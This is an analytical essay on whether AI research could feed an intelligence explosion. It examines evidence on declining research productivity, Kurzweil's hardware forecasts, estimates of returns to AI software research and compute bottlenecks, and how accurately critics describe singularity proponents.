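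Fields with similar yearly declines in research productivity can also have very different returns to research. Productivity fell by about 7 percent a year for chips and by 4 to 8 percent a year for crops. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. Crop yields, growing at 1.5 percent a year, take 46 years to double, and in that time research effort grew between eightfold and almost fortyfold. The returns parameter r is therefore about 5 for chips and only 0.2 to 0.3 for crops. If research effort had grown in proportion to the level of the technology itself, progress would have accelerated in chips but not in crops. A forecast for AI depends heavily on whether AI resembles chips or crops.

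### New technologies did not restore the old returns

Some critics of Bloom and colleagues say that progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology. Engineers built cars instead of breeding faster horses, so it hardly matters if faster horses get harder to breed. This argument is close to Kurzweil's account of one paradigm replacing another. Clancy describes two ways Bloom and colleagues tested it.

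The first test uses medicine, where doctors have gone from antibiotics to chemotherapy, gene therapy and mRNA vaccines. The number of years of life saved per clinical trial or scientific paper fell over the period as a whole, though it should have held up if each new kind of treatment had restored research productivity. The second test uses companies, which can drop an exhausted technology whenever another looks more profitable. They too needed more and more research for each percentage increase in sales, staff, sales per employee or market value. Other economists found the same among Chinese and German companies. The second test is weaker because a company's sales depend on many things besides its technology, such as the size of its market.

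Drug development shows an even steeper decline. Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2010. It fell about eightyfold in total, even though chemists gained automated screening and genetic engineering. The figure has recovered somewhat since 2010. Scannell attributes part of the decline to stricter regulators and to cheap older drugs that stay on the market, so each new drug has to be better than a growing list of existing ones. Drugs designed by machines would still have to satisfy regulators and improve on existing drugs.

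DNA sequencing is a better case for Kurzweil. Around 2008, laboratories switched to machines that read millions of fragments at once, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from roughly $7 million to under $10,000 in about four years. It has fallen much more slowly since. So a new paradigm can bring a huge gain at the right moment, but in medicine as a whole such gains were too rare or too small to keep research as productive as before.

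### Percentages or equal steps

Clancy uses maize to explain why economists disagree about the measure. American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and maize yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre every year. That was growth of 1.5 percent a year when yields were 100 bushels an acre, but only 1 percent when they reached 150. Bloom and colleagues would say that research productivity had fallen by a third. Others say that ideas were no harder to find, because the same amount of research still produced the same number of extra bushels. (The much larger rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues report for crops covers a narrower kind of research, aimed at improving particular crops.)

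Bloom and colleagues use percentages because, in standard growth models, steady percentage growth in income requires steady percentage growth in technology. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. The table compares the two measures using the figures above.

| | Rise in research effort | Percentage gain per researcher | Absolute gain per researcher |
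|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | Rose more than 100,000-fold |
| Crops, 1969–2009 | 6- to 24-fold | Fell 6- to 24-fold | Fell 3- to 13-fold |
| US economy since the 1930s | About 20-fold | Fell more than 20-fold | Fell about 20-fold, if each year's gain was equal |

Whether research productivity fell for chips depends on the measure. A researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip each year than one in 1971, but raised the total by a much smaller percentage. For crops and the economy, productivity fell on both measures. It also fell on both for drugs, because Scannell counted the number of drugs, not percentage growth.

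The assumption of equal yearly gains in the last row comes from Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*. He found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, rises by equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. The size of the yearly gain has changed only a few times, most recently around 1930. Callum Jones (not Charles), López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for this pattern in the United States. If they are right, falling percentage growth needs no special explanation. But the blogger himaginary (2022), in *Additive Growth*, quotes Philippon's caveat that this does not necessarily solve the puzzle about research. In many growth models, a rising number of researchers should make growth accelerate. If yearly gains stay equal while research grows twentyfold, each researcher contributes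 a twentieth as much.

A low return to added researchers (λ), Yudkowsky's explanation for the disappointing returns to science, can't explain why growth in maize yields slowed, because research effort barely changed. The maize figures fit a β of about 1, meaning that progress itself made further percentage gains harder. Clancy says the slowdown in American agriculture is also hard to blame on a changing climate or pests. Still, this is one crop in one country, and research institutions could have become less effective over those years. Clancy mentions several possible reasons, including companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the growing importance of citations to scientists' careers. Machines might avoid some of these problems.

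If equal effort produces equal gains, recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is constant, and a self-improving technology would be on the border between slowing down and speeding up.

### What patents show

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from the results of those ideas, such as higher crop yields. Asterisk points out that if breeders developed better seeds but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, therefore examine separately whether research produces ideas and whether ideas produce growth. They measure ideas using patents, which they link to records of all private American employers from 1977 to 2021.

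Their data reproduce the pattern that worried Bloom and colleagues. Research spending tripled, while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per dollar of research went up. Asterisk, citing an earlier version of the paper, reports that the average firm's patents per research dollar had risen by 50 percent since 1977 and that breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. Firms whose patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker.

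Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might be more important for growth and harder to find. Raw patent counts per dollar also fell among publicly traded companies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents dropped from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s as information and professional firms took over, so some of the rise may come from firms patenting different things.

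Even taken at face value, these results still show diminishing returns. In the early years, a firm that doubled its research spending got about 20 percent more patents. By the 2010s it got about 40 percent more, which is an improvement, but a firm still has to much more than double its spending to double its patents.

The results are also compatible with a β well above zero. The United States had issued about 4 million patents by 1977 and about 10 million by 2018. If that total is a rough measure of technology, and patents per dollar rose by 50 percent across the economy, then the yearly output of patents from a fixed research budget would have grown more slowly than the total. With a λ of 1, that implies a β of about 0.6. Individual ideas would be getting easier to find, even though each percentage increase in the stock of ideas would be getting harder to achieve. On that rough calculation,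 r would be about 1.7, above the threshold of 1, as it is for chips but not for crops.

If research still produces ideas, something else must be holding back growth. Asterisk attributes the slowdown to productive firms no longer winning as many customers from less productive ones, though nobody has clearly explained why that changed. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper on American manufacturing, suggests another reason. It finds that research raised a firm's productivity more in 2018 than in 1976, but that innovations also became obsolete sooner as rivals overtook them. Each firm could therefore earn more from its research while the economy as a whole gained little.

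EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that if Bloom and colleagues are right, adding a great many AI researchers is what the economy needs. If Fort and colleagues are right, the extra researchers would produce more inventions without removing the main obstacle to growth. That would weaken the case for an economic explosion more than the case for an explosion in AI software, because a company can use a better training method itself without waiting for a market to adopt it. Markets also explain little of the chip figures, since transistor density directly measures the technology and manufacturers adopted each improvement quickly.

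### Fewer disruptive papers

A separate debate is about whether scientists still make discoveries that change the direction of their field. The usual measure, the CD index, is based on how later papers cite a given paper. Each later paper scores 1 if it cites the given paper but none of that paper's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores, so if ten later papers split six, two and two among these cases, it is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper replaced the work it built on.

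*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies on the question, includes a 2017 paper in which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith found a decline in disruptiveness across 2.9 million American patents. Funk, Michael Park and Erin Leahey then studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

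Vincent Holst and colleagues replied in 2024 that missing data had produced much of the decline. When a database lacks a paper's references, it can't count later citations to them, so the paper automatically gets the highest possible score. Such gaps are more common in older records, so old papers look more disruptive than they were. Park, Leahey and Funk answered in 2025 that the decline remains after they correct for the missing data. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes the wider argument about research productivity as similarly unsettled, with critics also challenging the alternative explanations.

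Another of the 2023 findings may matter more than the dispute about the average. The number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. If the index measures anything important, science kept producing major changes of direction at about the same rate, but with many more scientists.

Clancy's other measures of science mostly point to a slowdown too, though each has weaknesses. Nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes before the 1970s went to discoveries from the previous twenty years, compared with about half today. That could mean recent science has been less impressive, or just that the committees have a longer backlog of discoveries to reward. The number of distinct phrases in equal samples of paper titles grew for most of the period after 1900 but has fallen since 2005, which suggests that more scientists are working on the same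 ideas.

### Kurzweil's hardware forecasts

In 2001 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of the human brain's capacity, around 2023. The table compares two Nvidia graphics cards, at their launch prices, with the curve behind that forecast. Prices are in 2001 dollars because Kurzweil's chart allowed for inflation. A chip can do more calculations per second if each number takes up fewer bits, so the comparison depends on the numerical precision used.

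| Card | Bits per number | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Year Kurzweil's curve reached this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (2022, $1,599) | 32 | 8.7 × 10^13 | 2016 |
| RTX 4090 (2022, $1,599) | 8 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 2020 |
| RTX 5090 (2025, $1,999) | 32 | 9.4 × 10^13 | 2016 |
| RTX 5090 (2025, $1,999) | 8 | 1.5 × 10^15 | 2020 |
| RTX 5090 (2025, $1,999) | 4 | 3.0 × 10^15 | 2021 |

On the most generous measure, the 2025 card falls short of the forecast for 2023 by a factor of six to seven and is about four years behind the forecast curve. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, it falls short by a factor of more than 200 and is over eight years behind. Even the generous figures make the hardware look better than it is. The 8-bit and 4-bit rows use Nvidia's advertised speeds, which assume that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. The prices also leave out the rest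 of the computer, and both cards often sold for more than the list price.

Kurzweil did allow for simpler arithmetic, so it is fair to credit him with the 4-bit figure, although he assumed at least a hundredfold saving and on this card 4-bit calculations are only 32 times as fast as 32-bit ones. He was also only about three years out on supercomputers. He expected one to reach the capacity of a brain by 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 did so in 2013. Being a few years late is a modest error for a forecast that covers a rise of several millionfold. (If a brain needs only 10^15 calculations per second, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, $1,000 already buys more than enough at 4-bit precision.)

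The double exponential that Kurzweil saw in twentieth-century data has not continued, and this is a bigger problem for him than the missed date. Between the two cards, calculations per dollar at a fixed precision rose by only about 8 percent in 27 months, whereas his curve implies more than a fivefold gain. Two cards are a small sample, and improvement was faster over the longer term. Erdil and Besiroglu reported that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. But that is still slower than Kurzweil's curve, on which the doubling time falls below one year by 2023.

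Specialised AI chips account for much of the progress that did occur. They contain large blocks of circuits that do little except multiply and add low-precision numbers, which is most of what a neural network needs. This makes them far more efficient, but they are still built from silicon transistors on integrated circuits, so they belong to Kurzweil's fifth paradigm and not his sixth. The gain is also hard to repeat, because engineers have already reduced the numbers from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4, and can't reduce them much further.

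Transistor density is still rising, but more slowly than before. Kurzweil had predicted that Moore's law would come to a complete stop by 2019. Nvidia's largest single piece of silicon had 54 billion transistors in 2020 and 104 billion in 2024, at about the same size, so the number took about four years to double instead of two. Meanwhile, Nvidia's annual spending on research and development rose from about $1.4 billion to $12.9 billion between its 2015 and 2025 financial years, though some of that went on software and networking.

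Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, with carbon nanotubes as the leading candidate. In 2010 he claimed he had been right about three-dimensional circuits, writing that many if not most chips used vertical stacking. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie called this simply wrong. He cited a 2008 market survey projecting that by 2015 three-dimensional devices would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and only 6 percent of the rest.

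Stacking has since become common in memory. Flash storage chips have hundreds of layers, AI processors sit next to stacks of memory, and some processors have extra memory on top. But the circuits that do the calculating are still mostly a single layer of transistors, partly because it is hard to remove heat from the middle of a stack. Nanotubes are much further behind. In 2019, when the best silicon chips had billions of transistors, researchers at MIT built a working processor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, about half the number in the silicon processor of IBM's first personal computer, released in 1981.

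Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that extending his trend was valid only if the necessary paradigms were available. No replacement for flat silicon processors was ready when their progress began to slow. Stacked memory and simpler arithmetic kept prices falling, but at well under half the rate he had forecast.

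## Evidence from AI research

On the evidence so far, returns to AI research fall between those for chips and those for crops. Most published estimates put the returns parameter r between 0.8 and 2, close enough to the threshold of 1 that a reasonable change of method can move an estimate across it. Most of these estimates also cover years when AI companies were buying far more compute, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

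### What more compute buys

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the gains on which Thorstad bases his point that exponential increases in compute bring only linear improvements. Their chess records go back to 1957. The table gives their estimates for all five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Observations |
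|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 33 |

The protein figure comes from only five systems, and the drilling figure can't hold for long because a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. BP was also running out of easy wells. With the same computing power, its success rate fell by about 14 percentage points a year, so it had to roughly double its computing power every year to keep that rate steady.

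Exponential growth in computing power made up for these diminishing returns while chips kept getting cheaper. Thompson and colleagues expected progress in many fields to slow as Moore's law weakened, because each step would then cost about ten times as much as the last.

How steep the returns look depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 Elo points, which multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four, so the odds rise roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. This is still a diminishing return, but it is far better than a logarithmic one. In weather forecasting, the average error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by a third of a degree, which is 6 percent of the 1972 error and 11 percent of the 2017 error, so the percentage improvement grew over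 time.

Measures of general AI ability have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many tests of AI systems into one number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a gain of about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. ECI scores have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, which fits Altman's claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources.

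Much the same progress looks more impressive when measured by METR's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of attempts. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the time horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and every 131 days from 2023. The paper attributes a little over half of this growth to compute and the rest to better algorithms. If training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by between three and five.

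An intelligence explosion depends on how much more research a better system gets done, not directly on either scale. Cunningham and colleagues build their test around that quantity. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which makes it rise with the 6.5th power of compute. This choice of scale doesn't affect the test, even though the exponent looks like strongly increasing returns. On a scale where capability responded less to compute, research would respond more to capability, and the two changes would cancel out.

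### Estimates of r

Most researchers who estimate r measure how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls, rather than measuring intelligence. They then divide that rate by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 1.33.

The table combines figures from Epoch AI's 2024 work on idea production, as reported by Forethought, with newer ones from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column shows what each figure would mean if AI did all the research.

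| Field | r | Range | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| AI software, four measures pooled (2026) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | 0.94 |
| Computer vision, three analyses | 1.2–1.4 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | – | 0.77 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
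| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | 0.61 |

Only the 2025 estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. It is one of the most relevant estimates, because language models are the most likely basis for automated researchers. But it covers a period of growing compute, like the others, and it attributes all the improvement to researchers.

The estimates also define r differently. Forethought uses all the research done so far, while the 2026 estimate divides the yearly growth of efficiency by the yearly growth of research staff. The two definitions give the same result if efficiency and staff have both been growing steadily. Ord's r has the same threshold but a different scale, so his figures can't go into the table. For example, when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, his r is 1.1 and the others' is 1.2.

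More importantly, several of these estimates measure the compute needed to train a system, but the feedback loop depends mainly on the compute needed to run one, because that determines how many automated researchers can run on the available chips. Training efficiency and running efficiency may or may not improve at similar rates.

Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. Forethought warns against relying on this figure, and close to half of the families hardly improved over several decades, so their r was near zero. Fields that attract attention because they are improving will tend to have a high r that may not last.

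Forethought starts from the computer vision figure to reach its initial guess that r is between 1 and 4. It allows up to a doubling for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, and plausibly another doubling for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. These adjustments, like the later cut for fixed hardware, are judgements, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

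### How fast efficiency improves

In the 2026 estimate, research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so r is above 1 if AI software becomes more than 2.4 times as efficient each year. Published rates of improvement vary widely, as the table shows. The last two rows come from Cunningham and colleagues, and the others come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

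| What improved | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training, leaving out gains that depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training for image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| All language-model software (2025 estimate) | 3.5-fold | 1.46 |
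| All language-model software (2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The figure for running open models measures the right kind of efficiency, but it is inferred from the falling prices of a small set of models over about a year and a half. Its 90 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and that range alone is consistent with an r from 0.5 to 2.2.

Another problem is that the staff figures mostly cover the period since late 2022, while two of the training estimates begin in 2012. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, r was higher then than the table implies. Counting chips as well as people lowers r. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, including compute for experiments, tripled every year. With that growth rate, a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency gives an r of 0.84 instead of 1.07.

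The very low figure in the first row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and projected the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and changes that would have helped a run of any size contributed only the remaining factor of 2.6. Measured in doublings, about nine-tenths of the progress depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite less extreme rates of efficiency gain from the same research, 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

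Such gains would not necessarily vanish if compute stopped growing, because companies could still use the algorithms they already had at the scale they had reached. The problem is finding more. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately extreme formula, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) · T

If T is 10, better algorithms raise capability, C, until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. After that, even if a million automated researchers kept improving A, C would stay at 100 until someone bought more chips.

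They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew larger runs were coming. If compute were fixed, researchers could look for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. That seems plausible, but we can't infer from historical rates how fast such a search would go.

### Doing research more cheaply and doing more of it

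Cheaper AI does not help with tasks that no AI can do, so *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a separate capability return, based on how quickly AI takes over new research tasks. It uses 96 tasks from METR's time-horizon tests, for which METR knows how long skilled people take. Longer tasks make up a smaller share of the total work, and the paper calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of what remains.

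Not all of that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, so the paper counts only the 46 percent of time-horizon growth that it attributes to software. The resulting capability return is 3.45, well above the threshold. It would still be about 1.35 if research tasks could not substitute for one another at all.

This assumes that real AI research has roughly the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. If long tasks were as common as the paper's range allows, the return would drop to about 1.4. It could then fall below 1 if the tasks were also harder to substitute for one another than the paper assumes. A task's length may also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Choosing a research direction can take an afternoon, but a system that can handle a week-long software task may still be bad at it.

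An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the paper finds that both do in 49 percent of 200,000 combinations of plausible values. That figure reflects only how the author chose to spread the inputs over the published evidence, so, as the paper acknowledges, it is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of that rate would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than measuring everything else in the model.

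Some of the remaining uncertainty arises because the model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute they need for their experiments.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, an intelligence explosion remains possible with a fixed supply of chips if r is high enough. If it is below 1, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find.

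Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as companies do when one input can replace the other. The paper's main calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58.

But the experiments were also getting bigger. If a company has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, the cost of an experiment rises with the size of that model. On that assumption, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests they had no good substitute for experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

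The second figure is weaker than it looks. The paper includes no yearly data on research compute, so its calculation uses a fixed ratio in which every company's research compute is always a third of its training compute. Adjusting for training compute then removes most of the variation that the calculation is meant to explain. The fixed ratio also determines how many large experiments a company can run, which is the quantity in question.

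The one-third ratio comes from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a very different estimate from Epoch AI, in which 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both.

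In the case between these two results, where the elasticity is exactly 1, an explosion would require r to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading models. On that figure, r would have to be above 3, and only the logic solvers in the earlier table have an r that high. An r of 1.5 would therefore be enough for an explosion if researchers can easily replace compute, but only half the required value if they are moderately good at replacing it.

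There are practical reasons to expect some substitution. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, or stop it as soon as the result is clear. But if small experiments always use a thousandth of the compute of large ones, switching to them gives companies a one-time thousandfold increase in the number of experiments they can run, and the elasticity does not change. To keep overcoming the limit, automated researchers would have to get steadily better at learning from small experiments.

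Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test that would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, but admit that it would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest surveying managers on how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

### Feedback in 2026

AI already does a noticeable share of AI research, so it should be possible to see whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI is getting stronger. Nearly all the data come from AI companies.

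Anthropic has divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI has automated each one. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks and has not published the task list, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

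Claude's share of the work has risen very fast, but at 26 percent it is not yet enough to transform the speed of research. Even if Claude did its share instantly and at no cost, and the staff moved to the remaining tasks, research would go at most 2.2 times as fast. That limit uses the central assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* about how well tasks can substitute for one another. If they could not substitute for one another at all, the limit would be 1.35 times.

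Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI's help is growing fast enough for progress to accelerate without any additional staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which counts as one unit, raises the ECI by 6.5 points, as much as a 2.7-fold increase in compute would. Each ECI point must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive.

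They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from around the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required research to become about ten times as productive.

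Other self-reported figures fall short too. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 percent per point. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, or about 14 percent per point, but lines of code are a poor measure of research.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures how much faster people work, but research needs compute as well. If labour makes up a third of research input, quadrupling labour productivity raises research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

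But their threshold is just as uncertain. If AI software has been improving tenfold a year, as in the highest estimate above, the return to research is about 2.1 and each ECI point need only add about 7 percent. Anthropic's survey figure would then meet the threshold, but the METR figures would not. An average since early 2025 could also hide a stronger effect in recent months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

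Some of the companies' other figures are consistent with this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding tools had risen a hundredfold in six months. The company probably finds the tools useful if it gives them so much more compute, but the increase doesn't measure what they achieve. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models.

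METR tested more directly whether more AI effort keeps producing more progress by having AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress once spending reached a few thousand dollars.

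Returns diminished steeply here, though this was a single run on one small problem. The result also bears on Thorstad's claim that easy discoveries run out because of the problem itself, whoever works on it. People were still finding improvements to NanoGPT, so there were still useful ideas that the agents couldn't find. More capable agents might get further, but spending more on the same ones would have achieved little.

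## Whether critics describe the proponents accurately

Critics are usually right that the proponents sound confident, but they often misstate what the proponents have overlooked. Kurzweil, Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom all discuss diminishing returns in print, so the criticism that proponents ignore them is much more accurate for Good than for these later writers. Some inaccurate descriptions still point to a real gap in the argument, because a proponent can discuss diminishing returns without solving the problem.

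The table compares critics' descriptions with the proponents' own texts. It includes a New York Times article in which Markoff (2016) explained the idea to general readers, and an interview with Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who used to work at Microsoft, from Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*. The last row covers how accurately Kurzweil describes people who disagree with him.

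| Who describes whom | Description | What the texts contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanier on Kurzweil | Growth goes on until we are "as big as the universe" | A series of S-curves, ending when we "saturate" the universe | Partly accurate: he joins several curves, but the end is very distant |
| Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, on Kurzweil | Obstacles "will undoubtedly melt away in the face of Moore's Law" | Moore's law will "die a dignified death" by 2019 | Inaccurate: he relied on what would replace it |
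| Thorstad on anyone who extends past trends | They "risk neglecting the likelihood that growth will flatten out" | Good leaves this out, but Kurzweil, Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom discuss it | Partly accurate: it fits Good |
| Thorstad on Chalmers | "Chalmers must deny that growth rates will diminish", at least for many generations | Each gain leads to a gain at least as large in proportion | Accurate about the thesis, though the conclusion could survive a slight decline |
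| Thorstad on Davidson and Roodman | They build "diminishing research productivity directly into their models" | Both assume that ideas get harder to find | Accurate |
| Kelly, quoted by Kurzweil, on Kurzweil | He makes "a very crude comparison" of neurons and transistors | Hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" | Partly accurate: he treats software separately, but takes several dates from hardware |
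| Thorstad on Bostrom | He overlooks that intelligence does not grow "in lockstep with hardware" | Growth in line with "Moore's law combined with software advances" | Partly accurate: Bostrom also counts software |
| Naam, in Gizmodo, on the word "singularity" | It wrongly implies that the graph would "suddenly go to infinity" | Kurzweil says growth rates "remain finite" | Inaccurate about Kurzweil, accurate about some other authors' equations |
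| Markoff on Vinge | Accelerating change "would inevitably lead to" superior machine intelligence | Nobody could stop it if it is possible, but it may not be possible | Partly accurate: it leaves out the condition |
| Kurzweil on other forecasters | They hold an "intuitive linear view" | Lanier, Naam and Thorstad all discuss exponential growth | Inaccurate about these critics, accurate about some forecasters |

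### Moore's law and endless growth

Rennie was describing how Kurzweil answers neuroscientists and AI researchers who think his timetable is unrealistic. Kurzweil does answer them by pointing to exponential progress, but by 2010 he had been predicting the end of Moore's law for years. Later in the same article, IEEE Spectrum refers more accurately to the law of accelerating returns. The difference is important because anyone who thinks Kurzweil relied on Moore's law will take slower progress in transistor density as a refutation. The proper test of his view is whether a replacement was ready in time. (The magazine also caused a misunderstanding of its own. An editor inserted the word "foolproof" after Rennie had checked the text, and Kurzweil made much of the word in his objection.)

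Kurzweil's wording encouraged this kind of criticism. In the 2001 essay, he asks whether exponential growth in computing will end with Moore's law, and answers "Don't bet on it." He calls it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits will come next, and says that "we can confidently predict" continued growth. It was not obvious, since most processors still calculate in a single layer of transistors. His 2006 reply to Kelly was more careful, making any forecast depend on new paradigms being available. A critic who had read only the 2001 essay would reasonably have found him overconfident.

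Lanier's postscript correctly reports that Kurzweil's curve spans five phases of technology, of which chips are one, and that Kurzweil expects nanotechnology or something else to take over from chips. Lanier then imagines dinosaurs debating their own growth, with a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting descendants big enough to touch the Moon, and soon afterwards as big as the universe. In his reply, which Edge published, Kurzweil pointed out that each S-curve levels off.

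The joke is fairer than it looks. Kurzweil does expect growth to end, but in the 2001 essay it ends when our civilisation has filled the universe with intelligence. He also says that, according to his models, physical limits will not matter this century. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, however it was arranged. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2090. By 2100, $1,000 would have to buy more than 40,000 tonnes of computer, all of it running at Lloyd's limit. His curve therefore becomes implausible well before he expects physical limits to matter.

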